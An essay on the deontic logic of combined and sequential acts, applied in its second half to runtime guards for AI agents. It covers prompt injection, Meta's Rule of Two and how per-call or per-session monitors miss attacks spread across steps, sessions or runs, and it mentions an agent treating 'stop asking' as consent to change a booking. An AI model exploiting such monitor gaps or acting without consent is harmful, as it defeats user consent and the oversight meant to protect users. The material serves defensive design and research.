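Lawyers often assume that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Segerberg calls this the closure principle. He shows that it is harmless to assume that every outcome is either legal or illegal, but that the principle can't hold for all acts, because applying it to the act that includes every outcome would make everything legal or everything illegal. He suggests applying it only to simple acts, those that have their own letter. But this doesn't work for the airlock. If a is permitted, so is opening both doors, and if a is forbidden, so is opening the inner door alone.

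The principle does hold for complete combinations. *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) describes a logic whose smallest acts, or atoms, specify exactly which acts occur in a step. Each atom is either legal or illegal, so "a alone" and "a with b" can differ in status, and the atoms' statuses determine the status of every other act. Segerberg's language has no atoms, because it contains infinitely many letters and any description of an act leaves open whether some further act accompanies it.

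The drawback is that n acts have 2ⁿ complete combinations, which is 1,024 for ten acts. Also, "alone" only means "without the other acts on the list", so if the list leaves out a pressure valve, the status of "a alone" doesn't determine whether the valve may be open.

### Opening one door and then the other

Boolean algebra has no operation for "and then". Meyer supplied one in 1988 by basing deontic logic on dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. In dynamic logic, a;b means doing a and then b. [a]φ means that φ is true after every way of doing a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one way of doing it. Meyer adds a proposition V, which is true in states where there is a violation, and defines the deontic operators from it:

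- F(a) = [a]V. An act is forbidden if it always ends in a violation.
- P(a) = ¬F(a). An act is permitted if it can end without one.
- O(a) = F(¬a). An act is obligatory if refraining from it is forbidden.

This P is a form of weak permission. When a sequence is permitted follows from the definitions:

1. P(a;b) is ¬[a;b]V, by the definitions of P and F.
2. This is equivalent to ¬[a][b]V, because every way of doing a and then b consists of a way of doing a followed by a way of doing b.
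3. This is ¬[a]F(b), by the definition of F.
4. This is equivalent to ⟨a⟩P(b), because if a doesn't always lead to a state where b is forbidden, it sometimes leads to one where b is permitted.

The sequence "a then b" is permitted exactly when a can lead to a state where b is permitted, whether or not b is permitted at the start.

The four airlock worlds, numbered as before, are now states that the crew can move between. State 4, with both doors open, is the only violation. The crew start in state 3, with both doors shut, and do one thing at a time. They may open the inner door, and they may open the outer door. But opening the inner door leads to state 1, and opening the outer door from there leads to state 4, so P(a) and P(b) are true and P(a;b) is false. If they shut the inner door in between, the sequence ends in state 2 and is permitted.

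The corresponding law for obligation is O(a;b) ↔ (O(a) ∧ [a]O(b)). A sequence is obligatory when its first act is obligatory now and its second will be obligatory after the first. To prove this, Meyer defines refraining from a sequence as either not doing a, or doing a and then not doing b. Both ways of refraining must be forbidden for the sequence to be obligatory, which gives the two halves of the law. For acts done together, he gets the familiar results that obligations agglomerate and distribute, while permissions only distribute. He attaches some technical conditions to these laws because his definition of refraining complicates the semantics.

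In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck instead define refraining from an act as doing something else. One sequence of acts counts as something else relative to another only if neither is the beginning of the other. Someone who ought to open the valve and then shut it has not refrained when she has only opened it, since she may still shut it.

### A violation on the way

Under Meyer's definitions, whether an act is permitted depends only on the state it ends in. Suppose the crew open the inner door, open the outer door, and then shut the outer door. They end in state 1, where there is no violation, so the sequence is permitted even though the cabin lost its air along the way.

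Ron van der Meyden raised a well-known objection to Meyer's logic. By the law for sequences, ⟨a⟩P(b) implies P(a;b), so if one may do something harmless after killing the president, one may kill the president and then do the harmless thing. Van der Meyden developed an alternative to deal with such cases in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1990). In Meyer's retelling of the example, the killer goes on to open a door, and in Ju and van Eijck's he surrenders to the police. Ju and van Eijck add that it may be forbidden to smoke in a room and yet permitted to smoke there and then leave.

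They also claim that on Meyer's account it could be obligatory to rescue the injured and then call an ambulance, but not obligatory to rescue the injured. This example doesn't seem to apply to Meyer's system as he describes it, because O(a;b) implies O(a) under his law for obligatory sequences.

Ju and van Eijck's own definitions take account of every state that an act passes through, apart from the starting state. An act is forbidden if every way of doing it goes through a bad state at some point, and permitted if some way of doing it stays in fine states throughout. The two approaches give these verdicts when the crew start with both doors shut:

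| Sequence | States reached | Norm on the end state | Norm on the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| open inner, shut inner, open outer | 1, 3, 2 | permitted | permitted |
| open inner, open outer | 1, 4 | forbidden | forbidden |
| open inner, open outer, shut outer | 1, 4, 1 | permitted | forbidden |

If a is forbidden as a process, then so is a;b, because doing b afterwards cannot remove a bad state from the path. Equivalently, permission to do a;b implies permission to do a, which is a form of distribution. This implication fails for norms on end states. In the last row, for example, the crew may do all three acts but may not do only the first two.

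Some norms concern only the final state. For example, a borrower may let a tent get muddy as long as he returns it clean. For the airlock, the president and most safety rules, the whole process matters. Even then, the verdict depends on how finely the logic divides an act into steps. If "open both doors and shut them again" counts as a single step, the logic doesn't represent the state in which both doors are open.

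Van der Meyden avoids part of this problem by classifying steps instead of states. A step from one state to another is either permitted ("green") or not, and a sequence is green if all its steps are. Suppose the crew shut the inner door and open the outer one in a single movement, going from state 1 to state 2. Both states are acceptable, but the drafters can still make the step itself a violation. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven later classified both states and steps, requiring that a green step from a green state always lead to a green state.

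Van der Meyden's logic also includes two kinds of permission. Someone who says "you can use my pen or pencil" offers a choice, but someone who says "you can use his pen or pencil" may only be reporting that the owner allows one of them, without knowing which. Van der Meyden expresses the first kind with a formula meaning that every way of doing an act that ends with a given result is green. For example, the crew could have permission to open the inner door in any way that leaves the outer door shut.

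Another repair keeps Meyer's definitions but makes violations permanent, so that once V is true it stays true. Killing the president and then opening a door would then end in a violation, but so would everything else the killer did for the rest of his life, and all of it would count as forbidden. Meyer, Dignum and Wieringa noticed the same effect whenever an act leaves an existing violation in place. With both doors open, a crew member who only sounds the alarm does something forbidden, because the doors are still open afterwards.

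They responded in 1994 by comparing the states before and after the act. Opening the second door creates a violation, and sounding the alarm leaves one in place. Shutting a door removes a violation, and opening the first door keeps the crew free of one. This separates the act that causes the violation from acts that merely follow it. They also used a separate violation marker for each norm, so that a violation of the door rule doesn't count against someone who complies with the alarm rule. The comparison still misses the lost air if we apply it to the whole sequence in the last row of the table, because that sequence begins and ends without a violation. If we apply it to each step, it shows that the second step creates one.

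### Using one permission and losing another

When the crew open the inner door, they lose their permission to open the outer one. We can describe this with two conditional permissions: "If the inner door is shut, you may open the outer door" and "If the outer door is shut, you may open the inner door." Both are always in force, but their conditions are not always met. While both doors are shut, the first rule implies that the crew may open the outer door, but that conclusion no longer holds once they open the inner one.

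The other way is to treat permission as a feature of the current state. In state 3, P(a) and P(b) are both true, and so are [a]F(b) and [b]F(a), so each act takes the crew to a state where the other is forbidden. *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic* (van Eijck and Ju 2016) distinguishes acts that change the world from acts that change legal relations. If the captain orders the crew to leave the outer door alone, they lose the same permission although neither door has moved, just as the orders in Lewis's game change what the Slave may do. A logic of states can treat both kinds of act alike if its states record the rules in force as well as the positions of the doors.

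Permissions do combine over time when a is permitted and b is permitted after every way of doing a, so that a;b is permitted. This also holds for norms on whole processes, since some way of doing a stays in fine states, and some way of doing b from the resulting state does too. This is the sequential counterpart of Huemer's principle about acts that are each appropriate whether or not one does the other.

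The argument extends to sequences of any length. Someone who does one thing at a time, and checks before each step that it is permitted in the current state, doesn't need to check combinations in advance. This works only if the current state contains everything that affects whether the next step is permitted. The airlock meets this condition, since the crew only need to look at the doors.

### The Chinese Wall

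Some rules depend on past acts as well as the present situation. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (David Brewer and Michael Nash, 1989) sets out a rule that a market analyst at a financial firm that advises companies must not advise a company's competitor after seeing confidential information about that company. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's requirements on this had the force of law.

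Their model groups files into datasets, one for each company, and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict of interest classes. An analyst may open a file if, compared with every file he has opened before, it belongs either to the same company or to a different class. He may therefore open any file first. Suppose the firm has files on Oil Company-A, Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the analyst starts with Oil Company-A, he may go on to Bank-A, but he may never open the files of Oil Company-B. If he starts with Oil Company-B, he may never open the files of Oil Company-A.

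A set of clients is jointly permitted for an analyst if it includes at most one from each class. The minimal forbidden sets are pairs of competitors, so checking pairs is enough, unlike in the case of the three spacewalkers. The one-per-class rule assumes that competition divides companies into separate classes. If a conglomerate competes with both an oil company and a bank that don't compete with each other, the companies can't be divided this way, but a list of forbidden pairs would still work.

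Brewer and Nash compare their rule with the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard account of military security in which labels on users and files determine access. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 ways to choose one company from each class. Under Bell–LaPadula, a manager could assign each analyst one of these combinations at the outset, which would keep the wall but remove the analyst's freedom to choose. Giving every analyst access to everything would restore that freedom but remove the wall.

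A fixed assignment also causes trouble when plans change. If one analyst falls ill and the firm wants another to take over a client, the replacement's permission depends on whether he has already opened a competitor's files, which the Bell–LaPadula labels don't record. Brewer and Nash therefore add a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each file. An entry starts as "false" and permanently becomes "true" when the analyst opens the file.

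The access history must be kept for each person, not for each combination of person and program. Otherwise, as Brewer and Nash point out, an analyst could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each.

A firm can end up with no analyst permitted to serve a client even when every analyst follows the rules. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each work for a different motor company and have all chosen Oil Company-A as well. Each choice was permitted when the analyst made it, but now none of them may open Oil Company-B's files, so the firm can't serve that company without hiring someone else. Checking each step prevents violations, but it doesn't prevent people from using up options that they will need later.

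### Where "always" stands

Temporal logic makes the difference between the airlock and the wall precise. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, which is the ordered record of the steps that an agent has taken in one run. G(φ) means that φ is true at every step from the present one onwards. The rule for the airlock is:

G(¬A ∨ ¬B)

At every step, at least one door is shut. For the wall, let X mean that the analyst has a file of Oil Company-A open, and Y that he has a file of Oil Company-B open. The direct translation is:

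G(X → G(¬Y)) ∧ G(Y → G(¬X))

Whenever he has one company's file open, he doesn't open the other's from then on. If both files were open at any points in the trace, the earlier one would rule out the later one, so the formula is true only if at least one of them is never open. It therefore has a shorter equivalent:

G(¬X) ∨ G(¬Y)

The two rules differ only in the scope of "always". The airlock rule requires that some door be shut at all times, but it can be a different door at different times. The wall requires that there be one company whose files stay shut throughout. The second condition implies the first, but not vice versa. Similarly, O(¬A ∨ ¬B) doesn't imply O(¬A) ∨ O(¬B).

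A trace of four steps shows the difference. The crew and the analyst do corresponding things, so the same truth values apply to both:

| Step | Crew | Analyst | A or X | B or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the inner door | opens a file of Oil Company-A | true | false |
| 2 | shut the inner door | closes the file | false | false |
| 3 | open the outer door | opens a file of Oil Company-B | false | true |
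| 4 | shut the outer door | closes the file | false | false |

The crew comply at every step. After step 1 they may not open the outer door, but shutting the inner door at step 2 restores the permission, and they open the outer door at step 3. The analyst breaks the rule at step 3. Closing the first file at step 2 makes no difference, because he still knows what he read. Closing the second file at step 4 does not repair the violation either.

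The airlock rule is state-based, since the position of the doors determines whether the crew are complying, whereas the wall is history-based. But this distinction depends on what counts as part of the state. Let X* mean that the analyst has opened a file of Oil Company-A at this step or an earlier one, and define Y* similarly. The wall then becomes G(¬X* ∨ ¬Y*), which has the same form as the airlock rule. On the trace above, X* is true from step 1 onwards and Y* from step 3 onwards, so the violation begins at step 3 and never ends.

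Brewer and Nash's table stores this information. Once the state includes it, checking each step before taking it is enough again. The permission to open the outer door can return because the crew can make A false, whereas no act makes X* false.

### Reading and then writing

The formula for the wall applies to each analyst's trace separately, so two analysts can each satisfy it and together defeat its purpose. In Brewer and Nash's example, one user has access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another has access to Oil Company-B and Bank-A. The first user copies information about Oil Company-A into Bank-A's files and the second reads it there, although neither has opened the files of two competitors.

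To prevent this, they add a rule that an analyst may write to a file only if he has access under the first rule and can't read unsanitised files from any other company. Sanitised information is disguised so that no one can tell which company it concerns, and everyone may read it. Brewer and Nash offer a proof that unsanitised information then stays within its own company's dataset. Lin, in *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, finds a major flaw in their original proof, but the conclusion still seems to hold. Anyone who has read an unsanitised file may write only to the same company's files, so information that passes between analysts through the files never leaves that company's dataset.

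The rule about writing depends on order, unlike the rule about reading. An analyst who has read only Oil Company-A's files may add a note to them and then open Bank-A's. If he opens Bank-A's files first, he may no longer add the note. If Z stands for "he has an unsanitised file of Bank-A open" and W for "he writes to a file of Oil Company-A", the rule is G(Z → G(¬W)). It does not include the corresponding formula G(W → G(¬Z)).

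When the analyst opens the second client's files, he also loses any permission to write to them, because he can read Oil Company-A's files. The rule stops the leak, but an analyst who has read the confidential files of two clients may not write to the files of either.

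## Rule systems for AI agents that must judge combined steps

Under the Chinese Wall policy, whether an analyst may open a file depends on which files he has opened before. Most safeguards for AI agents keep no record of an agent's earlier steps. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task. The model requests a tool, such as a calendar or a mail program. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. Each request is called a tool call.

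### Approving one call at a time

Usually a guard outside the model checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools, files and recipients, then allows or blocks it. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this per-action authorization in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that developers ship with tool-using agents are rules of this kind.

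Rules about the order of steps often have no guard. *Concordat* (2026) gives the example of an airline whose agent must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In almost every agent framework, this rule is only a sentence in the model's instructions. A customer who tells the agent to stop asking has not said yes, but a model may treat the remark as consent. A standard benchmark scored most such conversations as successes because the customer often ended up with the right booking.

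Per-action authorization assumes that a sequence of approved steps is itself approved, which is agglomeration for permission extended to sequences of any length. The assumption is harmless for the airlock if the guard checks the doors before each step. It fails when the guard checks only the current call and the harm also depends on something else, such as what the agent has already read or how much it has disclosed.

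OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription it uses is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so every component lets the payment through. But renewing commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. The planning inspector reasoned similarly about the two house extensions.

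### Four kinds of rule

How much a guard has to record depends on the kind of rule it enforces:

| What the rule is about | Example | What the guard must record | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | never delete the backup | nothing beyond the current call | prohibitions on acts |
| A set of acts | never use all three of these capabilities in one session | which acts have occurred | minimal forbidden sets |
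| A sequence | get consent before changing a booking | the trace | temporal logic or regular expressions |
| Several runs | never let a reply depend on a secret | two or more traces | logics of hyperproperties |

The airline's rule can be written as G(W → K*), where W means that the agent changes a booking and K* that the customer has agreed at an earlier step. But this formula is too weak, because it lets a customer's agreement to one change permit a different one. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that adds variables to regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences of symbols, so a rule can require the booked flight to be the one the customer approved.

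*VIGIL* (2026) extends the reference monitor, a component that every sensitive operation must pass through and that can stop any that breaks a rule. VIGIL's rules cover whole traces instead of single acts, and when a trace breaks a rule, the software also identifies the call responsible. When a rule covers several runs, there may be no such call.

A trace property is the set of traces that comply with some rule, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties, so it specifies which collections of runs are acceptable together. Hyperproperties can express policies that trace properties can't, such as rules on secure information flow.

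A hyperproperty reduces to a trace property exactly when a collection of runs is acceptable if and only if each of its runs is acceptable alone. This means that both agglomeration and distribution hold for runs. The trace property is then the set of runs that are acceptable alone.

Distribution fails for the requirement that the crew be free to open either airlock door first. Two runs, one starting with each door, together show that the crew have this freedom, but neither run alone does. Agglomeration fails in an example from Pandey and colleagues. An assistant that arranges meetings may reveal which hours its user is free, but its replies must not depend on why the user is busy at other times. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the user is free at the same hours but has a confidential interview instead of the meeting, and the assistant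 offers eleven o'clock. Either offer is fine alone, but together they show that the reason affected the reply.

A k-safety hyperproperty is one whose violations can each be shown by k finite traces, so the assistant's rule is 2-safety. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a related hierarchy, the k-hyperproperties, in which each level requires comparing one more trace. The first level consists of trace properties, which can be checked on each run in isolation. The hierarchy allows only conditions on all runs, so it excludes the crew's freedom to open either door, which, like permission in SDL, requires at least one run of a certain kind.

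### The Rule of Two

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for limiting the damage. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such instructions, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

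- U: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- S: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- E: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act without supervision by a person or another reliable check. An email assistant with all three could read an attacker's message, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack.

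The permitted sets are the empty set, the three single properties and the three pairs. Only {U, S, E} is forbidden. This is the pattern of the three spacewalkers, and no list of forbidden pairs can express it. There are only three pairs to choose from:

| Forbidden pairs on the list | Two-property sessions refused | Session with all three |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | allowed |
| any one | one of three | refused |
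| any two | two of three | refused |
| all three | all three | refused |

An empty list is too weak, and every other list refuses sessions that the rule allows. Those sessions are useful, as Meta's example of an agent for each pair shows. A travel assistant has U and S, and asks its user to confirm every booking. A web-browsing research assistant has U and E, and runs without access to private data. A coding agent has S and E, and processes only material from trusted authors. Forbidding U together with E to stop the attack on the email assistant would also rule out the research assistant.

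Meta also describes a case that a ban on the set {U, S, E} would exclude. An agent may begin with U and E, using the internet, and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate for good. By the end of the session it has had all three properties, though never all at once. If we define U* and S* like X* for the Chinese Wall, the following formula permits the switch:

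G(E → (¬U* ∨ ¬S*))

The agent may affect the outside world (E) only if it has not yet had both untrustworthy input (U) and private data (S). U and S need the star because whatever the model has read stays in its context window, the text it works from. E does not need one. Written as a list of forbidden sequences, this version of the rule has two entries, U-S-E and S-U-E. A ban on all three events in any order would list all six possible sequences. Meta does not state every condition under which a switch is safe, so the formula is only one reasonable reading.

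The rule limits an agent's abilities, whether or not it uses them. A developer can therefore comply by configuring the agent in advance, without a guard that monitors the trace. However, the rule also excludes a session in which the agent has all three abilities but would have used only two.

### A violation that no single run contains

Pandey and colleagues set out a global policy with five parts, four of which can be checked on one run. These four require the agent to stay within the user's task, not pass on material from untrusted sources in disallowed ways, disclose only what the user has consented to, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check. The fifth is the rule about purpose that the scheduling assistant broke.

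To state it, let low(t) be the declared purpose and the other ordinary inputs of run t, hi(t) the sensitive context, and obs(t) what the agent discloses. D picks out the part of the context that the purpose authorises the agent to use, here the free hours, and α picks out the aspects of the disclosure that matter. The rule requires, for any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

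The main theorem is that a guard that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. The proof is short:

1. Any run agrees with itself about everything, so a single run always satisfies the rule.
2. A guard that never raises a false alarm lets through every run that satisfies the rule.
3. Such a guard therefore lets every run through.

The result doesn't depend on how intelligent the guard is, so it would apply equally to a human supervisor. It follows almost directly from the definition, and how much it matters depends on whether a designer needs this rule. A designer could choose a stricter rule, such as always offering the earliest free hour. A guard with the calendar can check this on a single run, and any two runs with the same free hours then lead to the same offer. But the guard will also block a later hour that the assistant chose for some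 harmless reason, which is a false alarm under the original rule.

Under the paper's design rule, a designer can detect such violations by accepting false alarms, examining samples of runs afterwards, or comparing runs as they happen. The designer can also prevent them by generating each reply from the authorised information alone, but this requires an extra run and loses any benefit the other information would have brought. Comparison is inconclusive when the model's choices are partly random, since two replies may differ by chance. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can then guarantee a correct verdict.

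Pandey and colleagues also placed six published guardrail designs on a scale by what each observes, and worked out which of eight classes of failure each could detect. Asking a person to approve each tool call would catch none. The two strongest designs, Fides and SAFEFLOW, could detect seven, one of them only by also raising false alarms. None of the six compares runs, so all miss the rule about purpose. These counts are upper limits, because they worked from the designs and did not run the software.

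They then tested nine language models as guards, using ten scenarios like that of the scheduling assistant, each repeated three times. When the models judged each action separately, eight never blocked a violating pair of runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of 30 trials, but it also blocked one of the 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an openly forbidden act in every trial. When the same models judged the two runs side by side, eight found the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17.

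The theorem leads us to expect the models' failure on single actions, since nothing in any one action was wrong. The paired judges' success is harder to interpret because no model judged one complete run alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing more context from the effect of making a comparison. The results also don't include how often the paired judges objected to harmless pairs, and a judge that always objected would have scored 30 out of 30.

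A second experiment concerned consent, where a guard can detect the violation within one run. An agent based on Qwen3-30B had a limit on how much of a calendar it could disclose in total. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations, which is not a significant improvement. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The disclosure limit applies to the whole course of action, like a cap on the total risk of a flight, and the running-total guard enforces it by storing a single number.

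Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the hidden reason in any of 80 trials. An early analysis appeared to show a leak, but only because a program counted a word that happened to be phrased differently in the two conditions, although the hours offered were identical. Whether a pair of runs counts as showing a leak thus depends on α, the choice of which differences matter.

### A guarantee for complete lists

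Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a guard that remembers what an agent has done. The guard sorts tool calls into types, such as reading and external sending, and keeps a list X of pairs of types that must not both occur in a session. It blocks any call that would complete a listed pair. Six separate checks apply to each call, and the pairs belong to one of them. The main theorem about combinations assumes that every prohibited outcome requires at least one specific pair of types and that X contains such a pair for each outcome. It concludes that no sequence of admitted calls produces a prohibited outcome:

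1. Suppose that admitted calls did produce a prohibited outcome.
2. Then both types in some pair on the list occurred, one before the other.
3. When the agent requested the second, the first was already in the record, so the guard would have blocked the second.
4. The second call was therefore not admitted, which contradicts line 1.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the list must be complete. Second, the guard must admit calls one at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could each request one member of a pair at the same moment, and the guard would check both against a record that contains neither. Third, the list must stay fixed during the session, since a newly added pair may already have occurred.

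Applying this theorem to harms that need three acts can block too much. Any harm that needs U, S and E also needs U and S, so listing that pair as forbidden would satisfy the theorem's condition, but the guard would then refuse sessions that the Rule of Two allows. Muruaga therefore also uses lists of longer forbidden sequences. A companion result shows that the guard never lets a listed sequence occur, even with other steps in between.

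He tested the lists on public collections of simulated attacks. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | No defence | Complete list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30% | 60% |

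In the InjecAgent tests, the incomplete list lacked only one pair. The complete list did much less against direct harm, because the remaining cases are single acts within the agent's permissions, to which a rule about combinations does not apply. The stealthy attacks that got through used two kinds of tool that sent data out but that the benchmark classified as ordinary writing. If those tools had been classified correctly, a pair already on the list would have blocked the attacks.

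Muruaga also tested the guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. To simulate an agent completely under an attacker's control, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. The guard stopped every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts had succeeded without a defence, depending on the type of task. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attempts to manipulate records from 90.5% to 12.1%. However, agents completed fewer of their proper tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked calls and by 13.9 when nobody could. Muruaga acknowledges that the attacker in this test doesn't adapt to the guard over many steps.

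One feature of the system brings back agglomeration for permissions. Before a session starts, someone declares its task, including the types of act it involves. If the declaration explicitly authorises both members of a forbidden pair, the guard can drop the pair from the list, so that two permissions override the ban on their combination. The theorem then covers only the shorter list. Dropping the pair may be reasonable when one person has written a single task description with the combination in mind, since that is close to a joint permission. It is less reasonable when the description merely mentions both types for unrelated parts of the task. A declared task can't remove the longer forbidden sequences, so they are safer in this respect.

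### Declarative rules and their alternatives

The scores in Muruaga's tests depend on the list. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, ask whether how the rules are written also matters. They compare three versions of one policy. The declarative version uses answer set programming, in which the author states facts and rules and a solver derives what follows. The version they call heuristic is ordinary program code with scores and conditions. In the third, the open model gpt-oss-120b receives the same facts along with written instructions.

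ToolGuardian first checks whether to admit a tool, and later whether a particular call is permitted within the current task. In one example, a tool that queries a database and a tool that updates an online project board are both admitted, and each call is permitted by itself. But the solver blocks the workflow because a rule forbids an external update after a sensitive read unless an explicit exception allows it.

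The test of the second stage had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. Ravindran and Deochake also tested weakened versions of the heuristic and the language model:

| Version | Single calls correct | Composite cases correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative, full rules | 12/12 | 8/8 | 20/20 |
| Heuristic, full rules | 12/12 | 8/8 | 20/20 |
| Language model, full instructions | 12/12 | 8/8 | 20/20 |
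| Heuristic without rules on combinations | 12/12 | 4/8 | 16/20 |
| Heuristic, simplified further | 10/12 | 2/8 | 12/20 |
| Language model with reduced instructions | not given | not given | 15/20 |

Without rules on combinations, the heuristic still judged each individual call correctly but allowed four workflows that it should have blocked. Every version had the same detailed facts about the tools, so the missing rules explain the errors. This is good evidence that judging single acts accurately isn't enough to judge combinations accurately.

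The test does not show that declarative rules are more accurate, since all three full versions had perfect scores. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the scenarios together with the rules, and they treat the perfect scores as a check that the software implements the policy, not as evidence about real deployments. The reported scores also imply that 14 of the 20 scenarios called for a refusal, so a guard that refused everything would have scored 14. The language model with reduced instructions scored only 15, and Ravindran and Deochake didn't test a weakened declarative version. The declarative version's advantages are that it gives the same answer every time and that a reader can trace each refusal to a rule.

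### Whether to allow combinations that nobody listed

Muruaga's guard and ToolGuardian both allow a combination unless some rule excludes it, so joint permission is weak permission in these systems. Muruaga sorts 32 office tools from AgentDojo into eight types, which form 28 pairs. His list of excluded combinations contains seven of these pairs and eight longer sequences. The other 21 pairs are permitted only because they are not listed.

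*Sapien* takes the opposite approach. Its policies describe the allowed sequences of tool calls, and a call passes only if the steps so far, including the new one, could begin such a sequence. It refuses combinations that the policy writer did not foresee, which is closer to the static permission of input/output logic. A forgotten entry therefore blocks useful work instead of letting harm through, as it does under the first approach. This kind of mistake is easier to correct because the user notices and complains, whereas a harmful combination that nobody foresaw may go unnoticed.

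Refusing by default suits tasks with predictable steps, such as changing a flight, but agents are useful partly because nobody has to plan their steps in advance. *Sapien* therefore lets a policy include gaps, which the system fills with generated sub-policies during the run, and conditions in ordinary language, which a language model evaluates. Both make the policy more flexible, but they also bring back the kind of judgement that a fixed list was supposed to replace.

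A designer can also have the agent ask a person about unlisted combinations. Muruaga requires approval for calls whose impact score passes a threshold, where the score combines how irreversible the call is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data are. But each call is scored separately, so two low-impact calls that are dangerous together do not trigger the approval requirement. To cover such pairs, the designer would have to score the session as a whole.

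### How long to keep the record

Muruaga's guard loses its record when a session ends. In his own tests it blocked 23 of 24 attack variants, missing only one that extended over two sessions. Meta's rule also applies within a session, and a new session means a fresh context window. Clearing the context is enough only if nothing else carries over. If the agent saves notes and reads them in the next session, untrustworthy text or private data may come back with them, so U* and S* should stay true.

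A record that never expires avoids this problem but makes agents less useful over time, just as the Chinese Wall kept analysts from serving new clients. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system in which each document an agent opens can only tighten the limits on the rest of the session. If a tool that may read confidential files opens only public ones, the limits stay looser. This is more precise than restricting the agent according to everything it could have read, but one sensitive document early in a long session still restricts all the later steps.

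Some records should expire when the agent takes a later step. For example, one rule in *Tether* (2026) forbids uploading a file that the agent has copied from a sensitive one and has not rewritten since. The rule is easy to state when copying and writing are separate tools. A policy can only approximate it when the agent has one general tool that executes typed commands, because each step in the trace is then a string of text. Designers, like logicians, must therefore consider how to divide acts into steps. The record must also be accurate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats reliable information about where data came from as a precondition for any rule that depends on history.

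If an agent hands part of its task to another agent, one record must cover both agents' work on the task. Brewer and Nash made the same point about analysts who use two programs. Muruaga keeps one record for the whole chain of agents in a session, held by software that none of them controls.

### What "allow" permits

"Allow" can have several meanings even within one system. When ToolGuardian admits a tool, it establishes only that some use of the tool may be acceptable, as with the surgeon's permission to incise. Whether a call is permitted in the circumstances is a separate decision. Admission, the first stage, can also come with a warning or restrictions. With the fullest evidence about the tools, the declarative version admitted six of the eight harmless tools with restrictions and rejected the other two. A test that counts restricted admission as "allow" therefore makes the policy look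 more permissive than it is.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) ties permission more closely to the circumstances. Tools that change data stay blocked until confirmed facts satisfy every prerequisite in the policy, including the user's consent where the policy requires it. The supervising component must then unblock the tool, even if it has inferred further conditions that are not met. It therefore considers a permission together with all the stated duties, but no others. This works well if the policy is complete, but if the policy's writers overlooked a dangerous combination of steps, the supervisor would still have to unblock the tool.

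In Muruaga's system, an approval applies to one exact action with exact parameters, within one session, and the agent can use it only once. This prevents the agent from repeating an approved payment. Barker expressed the same single-use reading of permission in linear logic. Separate approvals for two payments still don't amount to approval for making both, so the guard must check the second payment against the record of the first.

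Muruaga also lets an organisation choose what happens when a call falls outside the declared task. The guard may refuse it, admit it and log it more closely, or admit it with a flag for later review. In the last two modes the agent can act outside the declared task, so a trace without refusals is not evidence that the agent stayed within it.

### When rules conflict

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between a permission and a prohibition is to let the prohibition win. In Muruaga's system, explicit exclusions in the declared task override its permissions, and the system refuses when authority is missing or ambiguous. When one agent delegates to another, the second may do only what both sets of rules permit and must respect every prohibition in either set. This fits the logic of the two notions, because an agent must obey all its prohibitions together, while permission for each of several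 acts doesn't imply permission to do them all.

If a rule blocks a combination and an exception permits it, the system must specify which prevails. In ToolGuardian, the exception prevails because the blocking rule applies only when no exception is present. Someone who writes an exception for one workflow should therefore attach it to that workflow and not to the general types of act involved. Otherwise it may also permit combinations they never considered.

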